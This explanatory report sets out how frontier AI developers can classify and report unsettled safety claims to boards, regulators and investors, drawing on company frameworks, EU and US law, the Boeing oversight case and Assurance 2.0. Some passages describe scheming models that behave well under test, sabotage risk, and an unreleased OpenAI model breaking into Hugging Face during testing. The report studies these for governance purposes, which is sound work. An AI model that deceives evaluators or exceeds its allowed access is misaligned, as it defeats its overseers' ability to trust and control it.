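# How frontier AI developers should report partial and unresolved safety assurance to boards and regulators

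## Safety cases, residual risk and the three kinds of assurance

Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Several times a year, each of them has to decide whether to train a new model, let its own staff use it, or release it to the public. The harms that matter most in these decisions are catastrophic. A model might help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a serious cyberattack, and a sufficiently capable model might act on aims its developer never intended. Nobody can yet tell by inspecting a model whether it will do such things, so developers base the decision on an argument about the model's safety, which is usually incomplete.

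### A safety case in miniature

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers in industries such as nuclear power have long written them. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) uses an example about cyber misuse. Its top claim, which the whole case is meant to establish, is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. Two subclaims support it. The first is that the model would not make attackers who use conventional methods more effective in any realistic setting, even with its safeguards off. The second is that the model poses no risk of novel kinds of attack.

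Each of these claims is true or false and needs support. For conventional attacks, the evidence might be a set of tests in which the model tries and fails to break into practice computer systems.

Suppose a reviewer points out that the testers gave the model one attempt at each system, while a real attacker could let it try a thousand times. This objection is a defeater, which is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of the argument. The testers can rerun the tests with a thousand attempts. If the model still fails, they have refuted the defeater, but if it breaks in, they have sustained it, which undermines the subclaim. Until somebody runs the tests, the defeater is open. Sometimes nobody can devise or afford the test, and the developer goes ahead anyway. A defeater that the developer could not remove, and has knowingly accepted and recorded, is a residual doubt.

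The example can also fail in a less obvious way, because the step from the two subclaims to the top claim assumes that "conventional" and "novel" attacks together cover everything that matters. This kind of assumption is called a sideclaim, and it needs support as much as the subclaims do.

### Risk and confidence

"The chance of serious harm is at most 1 in 1,000" is a claim about risk, while "we are 90% sure of that" expresses confidence in the claim. People often confuse the two, partly because both can be given as percentages. Barrett and colleagues use the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun all day tomorrow. If past forecasts of sun have been wrong one time in 20, it is more accurate to say that tomorrow will probably be sunny and that the forecaster is 95% confident in the forecast. The 95% describes the forecaster's methods and record, not the weather.

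The possibility that a safety claim is wrong can add more risk than the claim itself allows. Suppose assessors are 90% confident that the chance of harm is at most 1 in 1,000, but if they are wrong the true chance is 1 in 20. The overall chance could then be as high as 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.05, or about 6 in 1,000. That is about six times the stated limit, and most of it comes from the possibility that the assessors are wrong.

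A developer also has some freedom to trade the strength of a claim against its confidence in that claim. It can make a very strong claim, such as "this system poses no cyber risk", with little confidence. Or it can claim only that the chance of damage above some dollar figure is no more than a given percentage, and be more confident. A director who hears only the claim or only the confidence level cannot tell which the developer has done.

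Verbal ratings can hide the difference between a change in risk and a change in confidence. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating of catastrophic risk from misaligned models (models that act on unintended aims) from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the old rating and that it had raised the rating to reflect uncertainty. A reader who saw only the two ratings could have concluded that the models had become more dangerous.

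Residual risk, the likelihood and severity of harm that remain after counting the safeguards, belongs on the risk side of this divide. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk, requires the company to analyze residual risk for each threat in its Risk Reports, its periodic assessments of the dangers of its models. For example, a lock that burglars beat one time in 50 leaves a residual risk, while an owner who has never managed to get the lock tested, but records that and uses it anyway, has a residual doubt.

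### Argued, compensated, unresolved and failed

A claim is argued when evidence and reasoning support it and the developer has shown that any open defeater is negligible. Suppose a small model fails even beginners' hacking exercises, and outside experts try for weeks without success to improve its performance. One test log is missing, but three other tests cover the same ground. The claim that this model would not help a cyberattacker is still argued, because the missing log leaves only a negligible doubt.

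A claim is compensated when the developer has not established it but has shown that a separate measure limits the harm that would result if it were false. For example, Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that its models now pass most of its quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low. These results are not enough to argue that the risk is high either, and an extensive laboratory trial was ambiguous. The claim "this model would not help a novice make a biological weapon" therefore lacks adequate support. Anthropic uses classifiers, separate programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers. It also vets the users who get unfiltered access and pays outsiders who find general ways around the filters. If Anthropic can show that these measures work, the claim is compensated, though still not established.

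A claim is unresolved when nobody has established or refuted it and no adequate compensating measure exists. One example is the claim that the most capable states could not steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic cites the research institute RAND, which describes SL5, its security standard for stopping top-priority operations by the most cyber-capable institutions, as "currently not possible". An attempted theft from a particular company this year might still fail, but no developer can show that it would. The developer's filters would not compensate for a theft, because anyone who holds the weights can run the model without them.

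These labels are not Anthropic's own, and none of them fits a claim that has turned out to be false. Such a claim needs a fourth label, "failed". For example, The Next Web reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate them. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. A setting meant for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging, and many of the vendors that employed the contractors lacked screening good enough to make up for this. Any claim during those eleven months that the classifiers covered all outside users would have been false.

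Anthropic later searched the transcripts, and its staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the ones they read, but the claim was still false. Had the company reported it as "unresolved", a director would have thought the answer was not yet known, when the claim had already failed. An unresolved claim may justify waiting for more tests, while a failed one calls for a repair or a restriction, and for a review of everything that depended on it. The biological claim depended on the classifiers, so it also lost its compensating safeguard for that traffic. Anthropic said the discovery made other similar problems more likely, and it retroactively revised its February risk rating from "very low" to "low".

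A claim that proves false counts as "compensated" if another working measure contains the harm, and as "failed" if no other measure does so adequately.

### Why incomplete cases are normal

Barrett and colleagues note that some doubt remains in most safety cases in any industry. Tests only sample behavior, and a model that behaves well on ten thousand prompts may behave badly on the next. Unlike makers of aircraft software and car electronics, frontier AI developers have no engineering standard that sets how much rigor a given level of risk requires, so they must decide for themselves when they have done enough.

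Anthropic's laboratory studies in biology take so long that more powerful models are available before the results come in. Deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold is also getting harder. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the company's threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was becoming increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgment than it would like.

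The simplest argument for safety, that the model is too weak to do harm, is also becoming less convincing. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to assess the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4. The assessment took six months, drew on hundreds of people and produced a 60-page report. One finding was that current models can do "a lot of quite scary things" when nobody monitors them.

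The result is a wide range of cases in which a developer can show neither safety nor danger. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a February 2026 personal essay by the Anthropic employee who led the rewrite of the company's policy, calls this the "grey zone". Anthropic switched on stronger protections in May 2025 because its argument for low risk had become too weak to rely on. More than nine months later, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. The author expects this situation to last a long time.

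### Will complete cases ever arrive?

According to a 2025 argument, companies have less than a 20% chance of producing "high-assurance" safety cases for the most dangerous systems in time if, within four years, they build AI that beats top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. A high-assurance safety case is an argument, which outsiders can audit, that the total chance of an existential catastrophe from a company's AI over the company's whole life is below something like 0.25%.

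Part of the reasoning is about theft. A high-assurance case for AI that capable would very likely need SL5 security, which no company is close to achieving. The rest of the technical reasoning is about scheming, where a model behaves well under test to pursue other aims later. Good test results are weak evidence against scheming, because a schemer would produce them too. Even if all the evidence were favorable, the estimated probability of scheming would fall only to about 3%. A further twelvefold reduction would still be needed, mostly from monitoring and restricting the model, and there is an estimated chance of about 40% that no measures practical for a company would achieve even a tenfold reduction. Earlier AI systems could speed up the safety work, but the most helpful ones would be powerful enough to need safety cases of their own.

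Companies also have an incentive not to pause. A pause long enough to fix these problems could last years and would give less careful rivals the lead, so companies would continue without a safety case. On this view, a relatively responsible company arguably should continue.

These figures are personal judgments, and they depend heavily on how likely one thought scheming was to begin with. Some researchers are more hopeful. One proposal is to use a trusted model to check whether a slightly stronger one can be trusted, then repeat the process with successively stronger models. Its proponent thinks this could justify more than 90% confidence that even a superintelligent system is safe. But a 10% doubt is still 40 times the 0.25% bar, so someone much more optimistic about the technology could still expect companies to miss it.

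Company publications since then mostly support the argument, most strongly on incentives. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". Version 3.0 withdrew that commitment in February 2026. The current version recommends that the whole industry make a strong argument for safety at each danger threshold, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" its industry recommendations "unilaterally". It does promise to require such an argument, and to delay if necessary, when it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis, confirms that the company dropped its commitment to pause but stresses that it did not lower any existing safeguard.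 A separate piece, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees no plausible way to protect models against state-backed attackers within about two years without a pause or something close to one.

Still, companies have produced some documents that have the form of a safety case. Bowman's talk presents the Claude Opus 4 report as the first safety case from a frontier developer about misalignment, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, builds its argument from numbered claims. These documents do not provide high assurance, however. METR (2026), an independent evaluator that saw additional unpublished material, reviewed the *Risk Report*'s section on automated research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk. Most of this evidence comes from a single company, and the four years are not up. But a complete case is still a long way off, so boards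 have reason to ask questions before they receive one.

Incomplete safety cases are getting longer, and the August 2026 report runs to 186 pages. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi complains that Anthropic several times concedes an objection in the text but leaves its conclusion unchanged. A director who reads only the summary would see the conclusion but not the concession. Directors therefore need a way to find out what is unsettled without reading the whole case.

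## What boards and regulators decide, and what they must be told

How much a director or regulator needs to know about an incomplete safety case depends on what they can do about it. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, executives or internal bodies usually decide whether to go ahead, and directors mostly review the decision afterwards. The laws of the EU, California and New York require developers to report on risk and not to mislead people about it, but they do not require a regulator to approve a model before its release.

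### Anthropic: the board hears afterwards

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic's policy page, last updated on December 2, still lists it as current. In-house experts draft each Risk Report and collect criticism from colleagues. The report and the criticism go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. These two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for development and release. They then send the decision, the report and the criticism to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that can elect most of the directors. According to Anthropic (2026), the trustees are independent of its managers and investors and hold no equity.

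Anthropic's board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report when "marginal risk analysis" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. This is the argument that a company's models add relatively little danger because other developers' models pose the same danger anyway. For example, if three rival models already give dangerous help with pathogens, Anthropic might conclude that a fourth would change little, even though the absolute risk is high. Its report would then have to compare rivals' models and safeguards with its own, set out the benefits of continuing and describe what the company has done to warn the public. GovAI points out that Anthropic can use Risk Reports to signal that it finds the industry's risk unacceptable even if it proceeds.

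This trigger depends on the kind of argument, regardless of how much of the case is unsettled. If half the claims in a report were unresolved but the decision did not rely on an argument about rivals' models, the two executives could approve it alone. Whether marginal risk plays a "major role" is also a matter of judgment, and the policy leaves questions of interpretation to the Responsible Scaling Officer, one of the two executives whose approval is otherwise enough.

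Directors also get quarterly updates on staff reports of possible breaches of the policy, and prompt notice of any substantiated breach that involves a material safety risk. Since April 2026 the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it approves the reviewers. Even if the Trust doesn't demand one, Anthropic must arrange a review if a report covers a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions. But reviewers may get the report up to a week after the board does, and Anthropic asks them for comments within 30 days, so their criticism may reach directors well after the executives have decided. Anthropic hopes to complete future outside reviews before the board's own review.

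Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model. Between reports, it can start using a model internally and explain the decision in the next one. If it determines the model could pose significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish a separate analysis within 30 days. A director who relies on these documents could still learn of an unresolved claim weeks after staff have begun to depend on the model.

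Executives can also decide to pause releases. On November 30, 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Deciding when to end the pause will be easier if the company has recorded which claims were unresolved when the pause began.

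### OpenAI: executives accept the risk, and the board can reverse them

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* separates advice from decisions. The Safety Advisory Group, whose members are appointed by company leadership for one-year terms, receives a Capabilities Report with the results of tests for dangerous abilities. It also receives a Safeguards Report, which covers how severe harm could occur, the evidence that the safeguards work, the residual risk and "any notable limitations" of the information. The group can recommend deployment, request further evaluation, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose better ones. A request for further evaluation is the procedure's closest equivalent to the label "unresolved".

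The group cannot block a decision. The chief executive or a designee makes all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", and can do so without the group. The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes" and can demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. If OpenAI can confirm that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable safeguards, it may relax its own, and it does not require a board vote to do so. It must acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk.

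On paper, the directors come last, but the committee seems to have acted earlier. OpenAI (2025) wrote in an update for the Paris AI summit that the committee can delay a release until safety concerns are resolved. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, cites court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee has used this power. The coalition says there is limited evidence that the nonprofit is trying to fulfill its oversight role. Still, a committee that can delay a release until concerns are resolved needs a list of the open concerns, which a summary of residual risk would not provide.

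OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, after an unreleased model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was not running its new monitoring on that model because, as its chief scientist explained, it had underestimated what the model could do. Anyone approving a monitoring decision that depends on such an estimate should ask how confident the assessors are in it and what would happen if it were wrong.

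Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI classed a model as "Critical" for the first time, because of its ability to carry out cyberattacks. Under the framework, a Critical model needs sufficient safeguards during development, so executives have to accept or refuse residual risk long before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published later in September, supports a similar rule, under which developers would have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. OpenAI treats a full safety case as an aspiration and is working on a framework to codify the practice.

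### Google DeepMind: approval by a corporate body

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) centers on "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose severe risks without extra safeguards. According to the policy tracker ConductAtlas, a model that reaches one of these levels needs a safety case, which "an appropriate corporate governance body" must approve before general release. Version 2.0, from February 2025, gave three internal councils as examples of such bodies, but not the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

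This rule is stricter than those of the other two companies in one respect, because it requires approval of the safety case itself. Google DeepMind (2025) also promises "explicit determinations of risk acceptability". But *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new governance section thin and finds that the framework still relies on internal judgment. An Alphabet director should ask which body approves the case and whether it passes unresolved claims on to the board. *Google raises security to level 2+* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google has also added "tracked" levels below some of the critical ones. These could give directors an earlier warning if the company tells the board when a model reaches them.

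Directors should also know which unit the people who write the assessments work in. Staff whose unit deals with governments may feel pressure over how a finding will sound, which a director cannot see in the finished report. About 90 specialists who assess the risks of Google's Gemini models were due to move from DeepMind to the public policy and government relations unit in September 2026, according to a Russian news report, *Google выводит команду по оценке рисков ИИ из DeepMind* (Darth Sahara, 2026). The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). These reported changes do not show that the assessments have become worse.

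### The European Union: accepting a risk, and saying when the reasons lapse

Since August 2, 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". The European Commission gained the power to enforce this a year later. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed it.

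Signatories define in advance which risks they will accept. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about their tests and safeguards, and go ahead only if they judge the risks acceptable. They explain this judgment in a Safety and Security Model Report, which they send to the Commission's AI Office by the time the model enters the EU market, or in some cases up to 15 business days later. The full report is confidential. It must justify accepting the risks and give the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

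This last requirement is the most useful for unsettled claims, because it makes a developer write down possible defeaters before anyone has found them. For example, a justification might lapse if someone found a general way around the model's filters, and the AI Office could then ask whether this had happened. But the code does not require a developer to sort its claims into argued, compensated and unresolved, so a report could meet this requirement without showing which claims lack support.

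OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how one signatory applies these rules. OpenAI has sometimes counted an unresolved claim against a model, treating it as having crossed a danger threshold without direct evidence because it could not rule this out. If OpenAI has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its justification, it reassesses the risk and updates the Model Report as appropriate. For its most capable models, it also considers an update every six months, but it may skip one if it plans to release a more capable model in less than a month. That exception deserves regulators' attention because an unresolved claim about the old model may well apply to its successor.

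OpenAI also splits legal responsibility between subsidiaries. OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with the EU code, and its board oversees systemic risk for EU purposes. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in California. The Irish directors therefore need to be told about the unresolved claims too, even when the people who can settle them work in San Francisco.

### California and New York: disclosure without a limit on risk

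California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026. It places the most duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, who must publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model. The act defines catastrophic risk roughly as the risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident.

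The same developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months, unless the developer notifies the office of another reasonable schedule. The public has no right to see them. The summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before selling it, when customers and outside researchers have little chance to discover that a safety claim is false. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the office within 15 days. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

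SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from a developer's models or about how the developer manages that risk, but it sets no limit on residual risk. Statements made in good faith that are reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. The ban gives companies a reason to use the right label, since they can safely write "We have not established this" when it is true. But a developer that kept describing its filters as covering every outside user after finding that they did not would struggle to claim good faith.

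New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature first passed would have barred developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. Large developers will have to publish their safety frameworks and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will oversee these developers. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

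Congress could still override much of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, discusses a leaked Anthropic draft of a federal bill and doubts that it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

### The duty of oversight and the Boeing case

Directors owe their company a duty that filing reports with regulators does not discharge. Many large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must make a good-faith effort to stay informed about the company's central risks. The state's Court of Chancery set out this duty in its 1996 *Caremark* decision. Directors can be liable if they never tried to set up a system for reporting such risks to the board, or if they had one and consciously ignored its reports. Carelessness alone does not make them liable, and the court called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory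 in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on.

Boeing shareholders sued the company's directors for failing to oversee aircraft safety, and their case got further than most such claims. Two of the company's 737 MAX airliners had crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software that relied on a single sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down. The shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety, that the board did not regularly discuss it, and that no procedure required managers to bring safety problems to the directors. They also alleged that after the first crash, the directors accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe and delayed their own investigation.

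In September 2021 the court refused to dismiss the main claim against the directors. It treated safety as "mission critical" for an aircraft maker. Managers had dealt with safety and the federal regulator, but that did not amount to a system for informing the board. The directors' insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle the case. No court decided whether the allegations were true, so the ruling establishes only that directors could be liable if such facts were proved.

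The Boeing case gives frontier AI developers a reason to put unresolved safety claims on the board's agenda regularly, whether or not managers think them serious. Boeing's management did report to the directors, but the shareholders complained that nobody was required to tell the directors bad news. Requiring a list of unresolved and failed claims at each meeting would address that problem. Directors could then no longer plead ignorance of a failed safeguard they had read about, and if they knowingly did nothing, they would be exposed to the second kind of *Caremark* claim. Some lawyers may therefore want to keep the list short, but a board that avoids the information risks the first kind of claim and makes poor decisions.

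It is less certain how far the duty extends to AI. Delaware courts have been more willing to hold directors responsible for ignoring legal duties than for misjudging business risks, and Boeing operated under detailed safety regulation. Few AI safety laws applied to frontier developers before 2025. SB 53 and the AI Act have strengthened the comparison with Boeing, but no Delaware court has yet ruled on whether it holds for catastrophic AI risk.

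The company's legal form also affects how the duty of oversight applies. Alphabet is an ordinary Delaware corporation, so the duty applies in its usual form. But Alphabet has many businesses, and a plaintiff would have to argue that the safety of its AI models is as central to it as aircraft safety is to Boeing. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. They still owe the duty of oversight. Shareholders can sue to enforce it, but members of the public whom a model might harm cannot. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust are not directors, and their duties come from the trust's terms.

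OpenAI's main business is a public benefit corporation as well. Not For Private Gain describes how its parent nonprofit alone can appoint its directors, who must consider only the company's mission when they make safety and security decisions. The nonprofit has no shareholders to sue its board, so enforcement falls mainly to state attorneys general. OpenAI OpCo is a limited liability company, and Delaware allows the owners of such a company to limit or remove its managers' fiduciary duties by agreement. Irish law governs the directors of OpenAI Ireland. A *Caremark* claim could therefore reach only some of the people who receive a safety report, so a developer should not use liability to decide who sees it.

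### What a securities filing adds

Anthropic filed for an initial public offering in late October 2026 and began presenting it to investors on November 10, according to Anthropic's *Announcements*. The filing, a registration statement on Form S-1, must describe the material risks of buying the shares. Investors decide what the company is worth, not whether a model is safe to release. An unresolved safety claim could affect that value through lawsuits, lost customers or a halted release.

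Liability for a registration statement is stricter than the duty of oversight. Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue over a material misstatement, or an omission that makes the document misleading, without proving that anyone intended to deceive them. The company has almost no defense, but directors can escape liability by showing that they made a reasonable investigation and had good grounds to believe the statement. A director who has seen only a one-word risk rating would find this hard to show.

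In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that even a sincere opinion can mislead investors if it omits material facts about how the company reached it. If a company writes "we believe the risk is low" after its own assessors have told it that two supporting claims are unresolved, investors could argue that they took the sentence to mean the evidence was more complete than it was.

Companies have also been sued for describing a past event as a future possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court allowed investors to sue Alphabet, which had discovered a privacy flaw in its social network Google+ and then told investors that its risk factors had not materially changed. Developers could easily make the same mistake in a safety case. "Our safeguards may fail" is a fair warning about an unresolved claim, but it can mislead if the safeguards have already failed.

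### What each recipient needs to know

The table lists each decision and the facts about unresolved risk needed to make it. Some of these facts go beyond what the law or company policy requires.

| Recipient | Decision | Facts about unsettled risk |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executive, or other executives with final authority | Whether to train, use or release a model and accept the residual risk | Each unresolved or failed claim, what depends on it, what would settle it and how long that would take; evidence that any compensating measure works |
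| Anthropic's board and Long-Term Benefit Trust | Whether to challenge a decision, seek outside review or, where marginal risk plays a major role, approve the report | Claims still unresolved when the executives approved the report; staff objections; the absolute risk, stated without reference to rivals |
| OpenAI's board and its Safety and Security Committee | Whether to delay or reverse a decision | The Safety Advisory Group's advice and any departure from it; requests for testing that remain open; limits of the evidence |
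| Google DeepMind's approving body | Whether to approve a safety case before general release | Claims that lack support; safeguards that have not been tested under realistic conditions; doubts that Alphabet's board should hear about |
| EU AI Office | Whether to question a Model Report, investigate or seek restrictions | The acceptance criteria and safety margins; the conditions that would end the justification, and whether any has occurred |
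| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | Whether a report of internal risk or an incident needs a response; whether to enforce the law | Which models staff already use while claims about them are unresolved; failed safeguards, with dates of discovery and repair |
| New York's oversight office, from 2027 | Whether an incident or a published framework needs follow-up | Safety claims that the incident disproved; other models that rely on the same claims |
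| Investors in a public offering | Whether to buy, and at what price | Unresolved claims that could stop a release or bring large liabilities; failures that have already happened, described as such |

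## Finding doubts in a safety case and classifying each claim

A developer cannot tell a board or regulator which claims are unsettled until it has looked for doubts and recorded what became of each one. The work has six steps:

1. Write each claim so that it is either true or false.
2. Expose the sideclaims, the conditions on which each step of the argument depends.
3. Search for defeaters.
4. Investigate them, starting with the ones that matter most.
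5. Record the outcome.
6. Give each claim a status: argued, compensated, unresolved or failed.

The first five steps draw on Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases. Robin Bloomfield (City, University of London) and John Rushby (SRI International, a research institute) introduced it in *Assurance 2.0* (2020) and have revised it since.

### How Assurance 2.0 works

An assessor who uses Assurance 2.0 first checks whether the evidence and reasoning together logically establish the top claim, then challenges the argument with defeaters, and finally considers whether the developer can accept the doubts that remain. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets a demanding standard called indefeasibility. Developers and assessors must have considered all credible doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision.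 They can stop once they meet this standard, because doubts that could not change the decision can stay.

Probabilities are optional. Bloomfield and Rushby apply them only to arguments that have already passed the logical check, because a calculation can produce an acceptable probability even when the argument has a logical gap.

Their 2024 paper deals mainly with conventional systems, such as aircraft flight controls and nuclear power generation, and leaves AI to other work. They write that justified confidence requires a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Nobody has that understanding of a frontier model. Their earlier report, *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), warns that if a system uses machine learning, it may be infeasible to work out after it is built why it should be safe. A developer that applies the method honestly should therefore expect many of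 its claims to be unresolved, but the method is still useful because it identifies them.

### Writing claims and exposing sideclaims

"The model is acceptably safe" is too vague to disprove. A disprovable claim needs a defined system, a defined harm and usually a number.

Barrett and colleagues expand part of their cyber misuse case to show how this works. In their hypothetical example, a developer claims that it would detect any new type of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days of the attack first appearing. Three subclaims support this: monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day, staff update the safety case within five days, and the company takes the model offline within one day of learning that its safety claim no longer holds.

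The times for the three activities (one, five and one) add up to a total of seven only if each activity starts as soon as the previous one ends. This condition is the sideclaim. If an executive leaves the updated safety case unread over a long weekend, the company can miss its deadline even though all three subclaims are true. Assurance 2.0 requires the subclaims and the sideclaim together to guarantee the claim above them, so if they only make it likely, the argument is incomplete.

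Bloomfield and Rushby also separate what a test measured from what the developer wants to conclude. For example, staff may have shut the model down within a day during a drill, but the developer needs to claim that they would do the same in a real emergency, when, unlike in the drill, a shutdown would cost the company revenue.

Their best illustration of this gap comes from the Second World War. The US Army Air Force examined aircraft that had returned from combat and found more bullet holes per square foot in the fuselage (1.73) than in the engines (1.11). The statistician Abraham Wald recommended armoring the engines rather than the fuselage, because aircraft with badly damaged engines had not come back to be counted. A developer that judges its monitoring by the attacks it caught similarly risks overlooking the ones it missed.

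### Searching for defeaters

The people who write a safety case want it to succeed, and this affects what they notice. Barrett and colleagues compare these writers to a defense lawyer, whose one-sidedness does no harm as long as there is a prosecutor. They propose searching for doubts in stages, with the developer revising the case after each stage.

The team that builds the safety case searches for doubts first. For a cyber case, the team should include security experts, safety engineers and specialists in frontier AI. It holds regular sessions to attack its own argument. It can use language models to suggest defeaters and run a "pre-mortem", in which members imagine that the case has failed and ask what the most likely reason was. Internal challengers, who are experts from the same company with no direct part in building the case, then examine it. Outsiders such as testing organizations,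 government agencies and independent researchers follow.

Barrett and colleagues also provide a checklist, which includes questions about logic and bias. An argument might be circular because it cites an evaluation to show that a model lacks an ability, when the evaluation was designed on the assumption that AI systems lack that ability. Or "uplift", the extra help a model gives an attacker, might have a stricter meaning near the top of the argument than in the tests below. One question about bias is whether the team chose an unusually difficult test that the model was likely to fail. The checklist also covers whether the team has considered insiders as attackers, whether one safety case contradicts the assumptions of another, and whether the case includes any threat that is not being discussed in the literature.

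Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, tried the approach on a fictional robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for robots that work alongside people. One challenge to the company's plan for taking the agent down was that switching it off would not affect shipped robots already running its code. The study also treats a decision-maker's unease as a way to discover defeaters. This fits well with Assurance 2.0, in which a reviewer can attach a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to part of an argument, and somebody must later dismiss the doubt or sharpen it into a specific defeater. Directors without technical training can also raise doubts this way.

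The evidence that staged searches work is mostly anecdotal. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defense system, which found that the system could launch inadvertently. A participant credited the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. That is a good reason to use outsiders, but it does not show how many defeaters a typical review misses. The biases of developers and challengers cancel out only if the challengers have enough time and access. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that frontier developers do not give customers safety cases for their models, so customers cannot challenge those cases.

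### Choosing what to investigate first

A thorough search will produce more defeaters than a team can investigate before a release. Barrett and colleagues would start with those that threaten the logic of the argument, because new evidence is wasted on a step that does not follow. Next come the defeaters that would force the widest changes to the system or the argument if they proved right, since such changes can invalidate tests the team has already run. The team ranks the rest with a score:

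**priority = (probability + impact) ÷ effort**

Probability is the team's estimate of the chance that investigation will sustain the defeater. Impact is how much confidence in the main claim would rise if the team refuted the defeater, and effort is a relative estimate of the work involved. All three run from 0 to 1, and a team can weight them differently.

Two defeaters threaten the seven-day claim. The first is historical evidence that new kinds of cyberattack have gone undetected for weeks. The second is evidence that companies ignore shutdown procedures when decision-makers are under pressure to keep a system online. With invented figures and equal weights, Barrett and colleagues calculate:

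| Defeater | Probability | Impact | Effort | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks go undetected for weeks | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.6 | 1.38 |
| Pressure prevents a shutdown | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.8 | 0.85 |

The team would investigate the undetected attacks first, which seems right. But the formula gives impact too little influence, because its values are so small beside those for probability, and dividing by effort favors easy questions. A trivial doubt with a probability of 0.3, an impact of 0.01 and an effort of 0.1 would score 3.1 and rank first. Barrett and colleagues advise teams to test how sensitive the ranking is to the weights. A simpler fix is to multiply probability by impact instead of adding them, which gives the undetected attacks 0.10 and the trivial doubt 0.03.

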